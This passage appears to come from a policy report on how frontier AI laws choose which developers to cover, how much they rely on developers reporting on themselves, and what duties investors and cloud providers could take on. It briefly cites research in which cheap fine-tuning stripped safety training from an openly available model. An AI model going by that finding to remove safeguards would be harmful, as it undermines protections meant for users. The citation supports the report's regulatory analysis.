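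The weakness of a spending test, as the third row shows, is that a fixed dollar threshold covers fewer models of the same size each year as compute gets cheaper. SB 1047 required a model to meet both a compute test and a spending test, so the law would have covered fewer such models as prices fell. A spending test also needs a rule for developers that own their chips and have no rental bill, which is why SB 1047 used market prices. Its advantage is that someone outside the company can check spending against invoices and bank records.

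Revenue is also easy to check, but it has little to do with danger. The states apply the revenue test only after the compute test, so the retail chain has no duties. But the revenue test exempts the start-up from the framework, the audit and the fines, even though a company that can spend $278 million on a single training run could surely afford to write a safety framework. The start-up is also the developer most likely to be judgment proof, since it may have spent most of its money on compute, so liability is unlikely to restrain it.

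The legislature's stated reason, in SB 53's findings, is to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". But a company that has just used 2 × 10²⁶ operations is not obviously behind the frontier. A drafter who wants to spare poor developers should exempt those whose training runs are cheap, without considering revenue.

A test based on operations has problems too, because a developer can stay under a training threshold in several ways. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists four from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using far more compute on inference. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another that makes up the difference at inference. These figures are illustrative, but it is well established that more compute at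 inference can make up for less in training.

The rules also differ on what counts as training compute. The Commission's guidelines include compute used to generate artificial training data. The state acts list the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other material modifications", but don't mention artificial data. A developer could use a great deal of compute to produce such data and argue that none of it counts under those acts.

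*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, concludes that training compute works best as a first filter that is easy to apply. Test results and user numbers come later, the former only after training and the latter only after release. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as having 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models.

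### When several companies make one model

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in revenue pays a contractor with $80 million in revenue to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the EU's definition, the bank is the provider if it markets the model under its own name, since it has had the model developed. In California, the contractor has clearly "trained" the model, and the bank has arguably "initiated" the training by ordering it. But a frontier developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" the compute, and the bank can argue that only the contractor used it.

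If the bank is right, nobody has the heavier duties, because the contractor's revenue is too small and hiring a contractor doesn't make the bank its affiliate. A drafter can close this gap by covering anyone who trains a model "or has another person train it". In a related case, the first version of RAISE made anyone who bought all the rights in a frontier model responsible for it. The amended act only requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when the model is transferred.

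A consortium raises a similar problem. Suppose four companies each contribute 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a shared run of 1.2 × 10²⁶. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, so the four can count as one frontier developer. SB 53 has no such definition in its AI chapter. The Commission's guidelines treat the coordinator of a consortium, or sometimes the consortium itself, as the provider.

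The revenue test could let joint projects avoid these duties. If the four companies each own a quarter of a new joint venture, probably none of them controls it, so none is an affiliate and none of their revenue counts. The venture has no sales of its own. Four very rich companies could therefore train a frontier model through a developer that New York would treat as small. New York could argue that the four are a group acting in concert, but that argument might fail. For joint projects, the statute should count the combined revenue of every member that contributes money or compute.

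The hardest case is a company that modifies somebody else's model. The state acts count the compute of the original run plus any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". There are two ways to read this, and both have awkward results:

- *Only the company's own compute counts.* One company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and a second adds 5 × 10²⁵. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10²⁶, but neither company has reached the threshold, so there is no frontier developer.
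- *All the compute in the model counts.* A hospital group takes an openly available frontier model and fine-tunes it on medical notes with a tiny amount of compute. The hospital group is now a frontier developer, and with $500 million in revenue it is a large one.

California and New York refer to compute that "the person has used", which favours the first reading. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits those words and covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which leaves more room for the second reading. A court would probably interpret the Act to exclude the hospital, but the legislature could have excluded it in the text.

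The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a clearer test. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, the second company's modification uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 83% of the original's 6 × 10²⁵, so the second company is covered and the hospital isn't. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

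But a proportional rule is lenient towards modifications of the largest models. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, another company can add almost 10²⁶ without becoming a provider. That is nearly ten times the amount that would trigger the heavier duties for a company training a model from scratch. SB 1047 would have used a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. A drafter could combine the two rules by applying whichever threshold is lower.

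No compute rule will catch every dangerous modification. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's openly available models with a single chip and less than $200. The company that released the weights is better placed to prevent this, by testing what the model does without its safeguards before publishing the weights. Ansari, Williams and colleagues also argue that duties on the original developer, together with voluntary guidance, should come before direct regulation of the companies that modify models.

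### Regulating the company or the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should place duties on large AI companies. The trigger would be something like a company's annual spending on AI research and development, rather than the model, and they suggest $1 billion as a possible figure.

One argument for placing duties on the developer rather than on individual models is that the methods for building advanced models keep changing, so a threshold based on one method goes out of date. Another is that many of the risks don't belong to a particular model. A spy may steal a company's research secrets, or the company may use an unreleased model carelessly in its own laboratory, so it needs good security and management across everything it does. Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went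 to experiments, not final training runs, also supports this approach.

Bommasani and colleagues are wary of triggers based on characteristics of the developer, such as headcount. They argue that a small company can build an influential model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such triggers could miss DeepSeek and leading American laboratories, while catching huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

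The point about experimenters holds for measures such as headcount and revenue, but it is much weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because a retail chain doesn't spend $1 billion a year on AI research. The report's warning covers only generic measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry.

The DeepSeek example is as much of a problem for a compute trigger as for a spending trigger. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million. (The fourth developer in the table above borrows these figures.) Covering such a company requires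 a trigger based on test results or number of users, which will take effect late.

A spending trigger also has a weakness, because companies have some freedom in how they label their spending. Google would have to separate AI research from the rest of its engineering, and would have a reason to keep the AI research figure low. Auditors do check company accounts, though, unlike most estimates of training compute.

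The laws already largely regulate the company rather than individual models. Under SB 53, the framework, whistleblower protections and rules on internal use apply across the developer's work, and only the report on each new model is model-specific. The remaining dispute is mostly about which developers to cover. A statute could cover any developer that either trains a model above 10²⁶ operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a company that keeps every training run just below the compute threshold, and so few companies spend that much that the test is unlikely to burden one by accident.

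### The developer as default, and the trouble with self-reporting

The developer should by default be responsible for reporting a training run, testing the model and protecting its weights. It plans the run and is the only party in the chain that can change the model, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to know each one. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a handful today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

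The law firm also reads the three state acts as covering any developer whose models users in those states can access, wherever the company is based, though a foreign developer would be harder to fine.

The main weakness of these duties is that they depend almost entirely on what the developer reports about itself. The developer estimates its own compute and so decides whether the law applies to it. It then writes its own framework, judges whether an event was serious enough to report, and redacts trade secrets before publishing. This can work well if the developer is honest, but a dishonest one can avoid the later steps by never declaring that it has crossed the threshold.

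There is some evidence that letting companies decide whether a rule covers them can work badly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools but leaves each employer to decide whether its tool is covered. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the rest may have had no covered tool, and the problem is that outsiders can't tell which. AI developers are fewer and much more visible than employers in New York, so the result would probably be less extreme. A famous company can't easily hide a new flagship model, but it could more easily hide a model that it never releases, and a little-known company could hide more.

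Employees are one check on developers, and SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. If a developer punishes an employee who made a report, it must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so without the report. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who notices that a run is larger than the company admits has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

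Illinois's auditors are a stronger check. The developer must show them the unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the audit firm, and may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditors, so it can look for a more forgiving firm the following year. The audit tests whether the developer has met the act's requirements, including publishing and following its framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. A developer that doesn't admit to crossing the threshold won't hire an auditor at all.

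The regulator needs a measurement from somebody else to catch that developer. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions, and must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered. Compute meets this criterion fairly well because cloud providers can measure it, but neither SB 53 nor its two successors require them to keep or hand over records of a customer's use.

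## Duties on investors, lenders and grant-givers

A developer that hides a training run from the regulator may still have to describe it to the people paying for it. Investors often see plans and budgets before the developer has reserved chips, so they could supply some of the outside evidence that the state laws lack. The United States already imposes a duty on investors based on training compute, but only when they invest in certain foreign companies.

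That duty is part of the Outbound Investment Security Program, which the Treasury Department runs to keep American money and expertise from helping China's military and intelligence services. It isn't a safety rule, and an American who invests $1 billion in OpenAI has no duties under it. But investors have been subject to it for almost two years, and their experience is useful to anyone considering a similar duty for funders at home.

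### How the current rule works

President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023. The regulations are in US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), usually called Part 850 after their place in the Code of Federal Regulations, and they took effect on 2 January 2025. As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains, the duties turn on who is investing, what kind of deal it is and which company is on the other side. An investor therefore has to work through these steps:

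1. *Is the investor a US person?* This includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone who is in the country. A US person also answers for the foreign companies it controls. It must report their deals as if they were its own and take all reasonable steps to prevent the prohibited ones.
2. *Is the deal a covered transaction?* Buying shares counts, as does buying something that can turn into shares, such as a convertible note. So do joint ventures, some new building projects and some stakes in foreign investment funds. A loan counts only if it gives the lender rights that normally belong to an owner, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board.
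3. *Is the other company a covered foreign person?* Broadly, this means a company with close ties to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau that works on certain kinds of semiconductors, quantum technology or AI.
4. *Is the deal prohibited, notifiable or free?* For AI, this depends on the training compute and on what the system is for.

According to LexBlog, an investment is prohibited if the company develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Above 10²³, the investor may go ahead but must notify Treasury, generally within 30 days of completing the deal. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, the prohibition starts at 10²⁴. Regardless of compute, investments in AI meant for military use or mass surveillance are prohibited, and those in AI meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots require at least notification. Investments that meet none of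 these criteria are unrestricted.

The investor has to decide which tier a deal belongs to, as Export Compliance Daily reported when Treasury proposed the rule. Treasury does not approve deals individually. An investor breaks the rule only if it knew the relevant facts, but "knowledge" includes being aware that a fact is highly probable or having reason to know it. Avoiding awkward questions does not protect an investor, because Treasury can treat the failure to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" as reason to know.

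An investor can most easily check how much compute a company used for training by looking at its compute bill. At the H100 rental price assumed earlier ($2 an hour), 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which should be visible in a young company's accounts. But 10²³ operations cost only about $139,000, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary cloud expenses, so near the lower threshold the investor mostly has to rely on what the company reports.

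The US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American firms doing business in China, asked Treasury to limit the required inquiries to the parties to the transaction. The council had an obvious interest in a lighter duty, but a minority investor can probably question the company it is buying into much more easily than it can question that company's affiliates and partners.

Part 850 mainly tests a company as it stands when the deal is made, so it can miss what the company does later. A start-up that has trained only a small model may spend the new money on a training run a thousand times larger. If the investor did not know of that plan, it may have no further duty until it invests again.

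### About 100 notifications and one fine

Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about the first 21 months of the programme, according to the National Law Review (2026). A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) adds that they came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, and concerned semiconductors and AI. It is hard to tell whether this is a good result without knowing how many deals investors should have reported. The count also doesn't include investors who gave up on Chinese AI altogether, as some presumably have and as Treasury would welcome.

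Treasury began looking for missing reports early. Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) describes several enforcement inquiries that the law firm's clients received in the first week of May 2025. Treasury imposed its first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October. It fined Amidi, the American parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, $200,000 for not reporting an investment of $92,478. A Chinese fund that Amidi owned had made the investment in April 2025, in Noematrix, a Shanghai company developing AI for robots.

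The investment itself appears to have been legal. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) points out that Treasury penalised the failure to file a form and didn't explain how it set the penalty. Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring, without Amidi disclosing it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use investors as a source of information, because some investors will forget or refuse to file, and a regulator that can find a $92,478 investment by a Chinese fund can probably find many larger ones.

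However, the case does not show that a *compute* threshold can be enforced. Treasury did not say which provision made the deal notifiable. Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) suggests it was the robot control provision, which applies regardless of how much compute a system used. If so, no publicly known penalty has yet depended on a count of computing operations.

Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. For Amidi the maximum was about four times the investment, and it paid roughly half of that maximum. The maximum deters less when a prohibited deal is large. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and expects to make $3 million. The maximum fine is $20 million, so with a one in ten chance of paying it, the expected fine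 is $2 million and the deal is still worth doing. The chance would have to be above 15% for the fine alone to deter the investor.

Treasury can also force an investor to sell its stake, and wilful violations can currently lead to up to 20 years in prison. However, enforcement depends on Treasury finding the deal, which takes staff. Congress has authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new civilian employees.

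### Treasury's plan to drop the compute thresholds

The programme originally rested on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked, as President Trump did with Biden's reporting duty for developers. Congress wrote it into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, of 18 December 2025. The act adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the list of technologies, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries. But existing sanctions already block most American investment in the first four countries, and Treasury considers that Maduro's government no longer exists.

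On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed new regulations to carry out the act, US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), which the Federal Register published four days later at 91 FR 67396. They would form a new Part 851. The biggest change for AI is that the compute thresholds, the tests of intended use and the notification tier would all disappear. If a covered foreign person develops any AI system at all, an American could not make a covered investment in it. (The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", because an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to use that term. Despite the name, it covers very ordinary systems.)

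The table below shows what this would mean for six invented Chinese companies. None of them has military customers.

| Company's product | Training compute | Part 850 | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large general-purpose model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| General-purpose model the size of DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Notify | Prohibited |
| Model trained on protein and DNA sequences | 2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited |
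| Control software for warehouse robots | 10²¹ | Notify | Prohibited |
| Translation app with a small model | 10²² | Free | Prohibited |
| Shoes; uses a bought-in chatbot for its own staff | None | Free | Free |

The proposal exempts strictly internal, non-commercial use of somebody else's system, so the shoe company is exempt. If the company built a shopping assistant on the same chatbot and sold it to other shops, it would probably count as a developer, because the definition includes extending the abilities of a third party's model.

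Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes Treasury's two reasons, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" and that end uses have become "more challenging to isolate". The second row of the table supports the first. DeepSeek's V3 was among the most capable openly available models when it came out, but the compute test alone would have let an American buy shares in its developer after filing a form.

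Still, an inadequate threshold doesn't have to lead to a flat ban. The COINS Act does not require one, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), because it lets Treasury set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable AI. Treasury could, for instance, lower the prohibition threshold to 10²⁴ operations and require notification of every investment in AI below it. That would have prohibited investment in DeepSeek's V3, left the translation app open to investors and given Treasury a much fuller record of AI investment.

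The ban would spare investors from estimating operations, but they would have to decide whether a company "develops" AI. That would be hard to judge because a large share of technology companies now add something of their own to a model they have bought. The National Law Review lists the point at which using AI becomes developing it among the open questions.

Lawmakers shouldn't take the proposal as proof that compute thresholds have failed in general. Treasury wants to deny money to a rival country's technology companies, so it loses little if a ban also hits a harmless translation app. A domestic safety rule that prohibited investment in every AI company would destroy the industry it was meant to make safer. A domestic rule therefore needs a way to identify dangerous projects, and compute may be good enough for a first filter even if Treasury is right that it isn't sufficient on its own.

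Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026. Treasury can then adopt the ban, narrow it or abandon it. Holland & Knight notes that Treasury has invited suggestions for alternatives. The COINS Act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027. Part 850 and its thresholds continue to apply until new regulations take effect, and the new regulations would not apply to earlier deals.

### Why most passive investors and banks are exempt

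Both the current rule and the proposal exempt a large amount of investment. Americans may buy publicly traded securities and shares in registered funds. They may also join a foreign investment fund as limited partners, who supply money without managing the fund, if they commit no more than $2 million or have a binding promise that the fund won't use their money for a deal the rules would forbid. Investors lose most of these exceptions if they get more influence over the company than a small shareholder normally has, for example through a board seat.

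The proposal adds exceptions for bank lending and for underwriters, which briefly hold a company's shares while selling them to the public. It also exempts notifiable deals of up to $50,000, according to both Holland & Knight and the National Law Review, but this would not cover a $40,000 investment in a Chinese AI start-up. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) instead describes the exemption as applying to the whole rule.

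These exceptions make sense given Treasury's concerns. Capacity's *US Treasury Department restricts US investments in Chinese AI, chips* reports that Paul Rosen, the official then responsible for the programme, spoke of the "intangible benefits" that come with investment, such as managerial help and access to talent. A venture capitalist on the board can provide those, but a pension fund that buys shares on a stock exchange can't, and its money usually goes to another shareholder rather than the company.

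If the Abilene campus were in China, with Chinese companies in place of OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe, the American rule would clearly cover Microsoft's 27% stake in the developer. It would not cover JPMorgan's construction loans unless they came with owner-like rights. Blue Owl's share of the buildings would probably escape the AI provisions too, since a landlord doesn't develop AI. Part 850 separately prohibits investment in companies that install certain supercomputers, which might include Oracle's Chinese counterpart. The rule therefore places its compute-based duty on the funders closest to the developer, who are also the most likely to know something about its models.

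### Conditions attached to grants

A government that pays for research can set conditions on its grants without regulating anyone else. The United States has tried this with synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers and which a malicious customer could use to build a dangerous virus. In April 2024 the White House science office published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, under which researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen ordered sequences and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records.

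Under this arrangement, researchers only need to know whether their supplier has declared that it follows the framework, not which sequences are dangerous. The supplier has the technical knowledge and does the screening, and it has a reason to do so because it could otherwise lose federally funded customers.

The condition was due to start in spring 2025, but on 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order called for tougher enforcement, under which an institution that broke the new terms could lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life-science grants. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement, so a drafter citing the framework as a precedent should check which version, if any, now binds grant recipients.

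The equivalent for AI would be simple to write. A grant that pays for computing time could require the recipient to rent only from cloud providers that check their customers and keep records of large training runs. A private foundation could put the same requirement in its contracts.

But such a condition only affects people who need the grant. Federal money pays for a large part of academic biology, so suppliers of DNA have a strong reason to satisfy federally funded customers. It pays for very little of the compute used for the leading AI models, and losing a research grant would hardly affect a company such as OpenAI. Grant conditions cost little and might improve the habits of universities and small cloud providers, but they can't be the main control on large training runs.

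### Whether to bind the funders of domestic developers

Part 850 applies only to outbound investment, so a legislature that wanted similar duties for investment in American developers would have to write a new rule. The best argument for one is that a developer planning a $5 billion expansion needs the money before it can book the chips. An investor that pays in instalments can withhold the second if the developer hasn't done the safety tests it promised. Banks already use their funding this way when they attach environmental conditions to large project loans.

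Investors are unlikely to do much of this voluntarily. When a successful developer is offered more money than it needs, an investor that insists on safety conditions loses its place to one that doesn't. A legal duty would help because every investor it covers would have to make the same demand. Foreign investors might still offer easier terms, which is one reason the COINS Act encourages American agencies to help allied countries set up their own programmes.

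Funders also tend to be rich, which matters if the developer can't pay for the harm it causes. The developer in the earlier example has $200 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. Suppose ten investors each own a tenth of the developer, and the law makes each liable for a tenth of whatever it can't pay. (This would require a statute, because shareholders can normally lose only what they put in.) Each investor's share of the precaution's cost is $2 million, but the precaution cuts each one's expected liability from $9.8 million to $4.9 million, so all ten should want it.

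But somebody has to make sure that the developer takes the precaution. If that costs $5 million in expert time, the investors as a group still gain, because they spend $25 million in total to save $49 million. An investor who paid for the experts without help from the others would spend $7 million to save $4.9 million, so each will hope that another investor does it. The problem is far worse with a thousand shareholders. A drafter can reduce it by giving the duty to whoever leads the investment round, or to anyone with more than, say, 20% of the shares.

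Liability would also deter investors, just as it would lead a cloud provider to refuse customers it can't tell apart. An investor who put in $20 million could owe $980 million after a disaster. Lenders whose borrowers owned contaminated land had the same worry under US pollution law.

A more basic weakness is that investors lack the technical knowledge these duties would require. Financial firms are reasonably good at finding out who they are dealing with, and the law already requires them to do so. In June 2025 Treasury's sanctions office fined the investment firm GVA Capital nearly a quarter of a billion dollars for continuing to manage a sanctioned Russian's assets through his nephew. According to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025), the office described investment professionals as "gatekeepers" in preventing sanctions evasion. But a sanctions check involves finding out whether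 a person is on a list. Investors would need very different staff to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly, and most have no reason to employ them.

The regulator can supply some of the missing knowledge. Under the proposed Part 851, an investor making its inquiry would have to consider anything Treasury has told it about the company, and could ask Treasury for a non-binding opinion on a specific deal. Treasury has also raised the possibility of a public database of covered companies, but doesn't plan to publish one for now. A bank or a fund would find a list of developers in breach of their safety duties much easier to use than a threshold measured in computing operations.

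Duties on outside funders will do little to govern developers that have none. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get most of their chips from their parent companies, which have huge advertising revenues. Epoch AI estimates that the two used about 42% of the five leading developers' compute in December 2025. The parent companies have shareholders and bondholders, but these investors finance the whole company and are not asked to approve training runs. DeepSeek grew with money from a Chinese hedge fund run by its founder, so it also had no independent investor to impose conditions.

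These weaknesses mostly affect duties to judge, refuse or compensate. A duty to report is much less demanding for an investor. For example, anyone leading an investment of more than $100 million in an AI developer could be required to obtain a written statement of the large training runs planned for the next year and send the regulator a copy. The investor wouldn't have to understand or verify the statement, and the cost would be trivial next to the legal fees on a deal of that size.

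The statement would be a useful check on the developer's own report, even though both come from the developer, because the developer has opposite reasons to shade the truth in them. It wants investors to believe that its next model will be enormous, and it may want the regulator to believe that the same model is just under 10²⁶ operations. If the figures differ, the regulator has reason to investigate, and a developer that gives investors a false figure to make the two match risks a lawsuit for securities fraud. However, plans do change after the money arrives, and the company that rents out the chips, not the investor, has records of how much compute the developer went on to use.

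## Duties on cloud providers

A cloud provider charges for chips by the hour, so it already has records of how much computing power each customer used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose that providers use these records, and their control over the machines, to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Developers would keep their own duties, and providers would help the regulator check whether developers had met them.

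Suppose a developer rents 50,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider for 180 days, which costs $432 million at $2 per chip per hour. As securer, the provider guards the building and runs the firewalls, while the developer controls which of its own staff can log in. As record keeper, the provider stores details of the developer and its usage and hands them over when the law requires it. As verifier, it checks who the developer is and whether the usage matches what the developer declared, for instance that it is training several small models rather than one large one. As enforcer, it can slow or cut off the developer's access.

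These roles require very different amounts of judgement. A provider can store invoices without anyone reading them, but a verifier has to decide whether a discrepancy is innocent. An order to cut off a customer could be based on evidence from the police, so enforcement doesn't have to depend on the provider's own checks. A provider that finds a late form should probably report it and leave the machines running.

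Security is the least controversial role, since customers already pay for it. But Heim and colleagues think current practice protects advanced models mainly against opportunistic thieves, and almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups. A security duty would therefore have to set a higher standard than most customers now demand.

### What billing and hardware data reveal

The table below follows Heim and colleagues, who drew on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers.

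| Data | What it helps to establish | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Training or inference; approximate compute | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by running less efficiently |
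| Activity of the processors and memory in each machine | The same, more precisely | Some providers do | Partly, by running less efficiently |
| Code, training data, settings | What the model is and how the developer tested it | No | Does not arise |

The provider can estimate compute from these records by the multiplication described earlier. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 50,000 of them could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 180 days. If the chips average 40% of their peak, as in the earlier examples, the total is 3.1 × 10²⁶. The provider can refine this estimate by measuring how busy the chips were.

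However, that total covers everything the customer did, while a compute threshold usually applies to a single model. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a developer's total usage could be two to four times the compute used for the actual training, because development takes repeated attempts. On that basis, training the customer's model took between 7.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the provider can't tell whether it crossed a threshold of 10²⁶. The total is still high enough that somebody should ask, and the provider can immediately rule out a customer whose total is only 10²⁴. Training spread over many sites is harder to add up, especially when the sites belong to different companies.

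To narrow the range, the provider must work out which part of the usage was training. The size of the order is a clue, because few customers need tens of thousands of connected chips for anything else. Large training runs also keep the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the outside world. Training and inference also differ in power use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that training left room for only about 3% more equipment on the same power supply, because the chips all peak together, compared with about 21% for inference.

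Researchers have trained classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs into types, on signals like these. Heim and colleagues report that one reached 95% accuracy on data from a computing centre at MIT, but they warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates billing records as usable now, but classification as ready only where customers cooperate.

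A later test in June, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), included disguised training. The researchers ran about 1,400 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine signals once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, without looking at any code or data. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, recognising 98.9% of the training jobs and wrongly flagging about 3% of the rest. Accuracy falls when a customer disguises its training, though the disguise usually slows the training down.

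A 3% false alarm rate is still a problem if undeclared training is rare. Suppose a provider runs the classifier on 1,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and 20 of the declarations are false. The classifier will catch nearly all 20, but it will also flag about 30 of the 980 correctly declared jobs, so most of its alarms will be wrong. The provider should therefore ask the customer about an alarm before reporting it. The experiments also used machines with at most eight chips, so the classifier's accuracy may differ in a data centre with 50,000.

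None of this data reveals the developer's training data or safety tests. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. Chips such as the H100 contain a sealed area that can prove certain facts about a program to an outsider while hiding the rest, so a developer might be able to prove that it ran a test without revealing the model. These methods were unproven in commercial use when they wrote. For now, a provider required to certify a customer's safety testing would have to rely on what the customer said.

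### From hackers to training runs

American proposals for checking cloud customers began as a response to hacking. In Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring US providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would cover infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The order wasn't about AI and didn't distinguish between a person renting one server and a company renting thousands.

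Egan and Heim proposed checking far fewer customers in much more detail. The check would apply to domestic and foreign customers whose total compute approached a threshold set near that of the largest models of the day. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and a general description of what the compute is for. It would report customers that match a government profile of high risk, such as those whose source of funding is unclear.

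The provider would also track each customer's running total, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the customer with 50,000 chips would trigger the warnings after 29 and 46 days and reach the threshold on day 58. If the provider hadn't completed its check by then, it would have to end the customer's access. The provider would normally have completed the check long before, because a customer can't rent 50,000 chips without negotiating with a sales team.

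President Biden adopted part of this idea the same month, October 2023, in Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports when foreign customers train very large models on American clouds. A separate provision required companies to report the location and capacity of any cluster (a group of connected machines) with fast enough networking and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second.

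In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders' instructions on foreign customers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) divides the rule into three parts. Providers would need a customer identification programme like a bank's. Commerce could prohibit or restrict dealings with people or countries involved in malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to report foreign customers' use of their services to train large AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition of a large model could have covered every model above a certain size, but Commerce put off setting that size.

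The identification programme drew much of the criticism because it would have applied to every foreign customer, however small. It would also have burdened domestic customers somewhat, since providers would have had to ask every customer to find out which were foreign. Heim and colleagues record complaints that the programme would do little against hackers but would harm privacy and make American providers less competitive.

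The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports on training. The identity checks kept their legal basis in Order 13984, which Trump had signed himself. In 2026, the government addressed the rental of advanced chips again in an export rule.

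California's SB 1047 would have gone further on domestic customers. It would have applied to anyone operating a cluster with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model the bill covered. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records for the state's attorney general for seven years. It would also have had to be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left these duties out.

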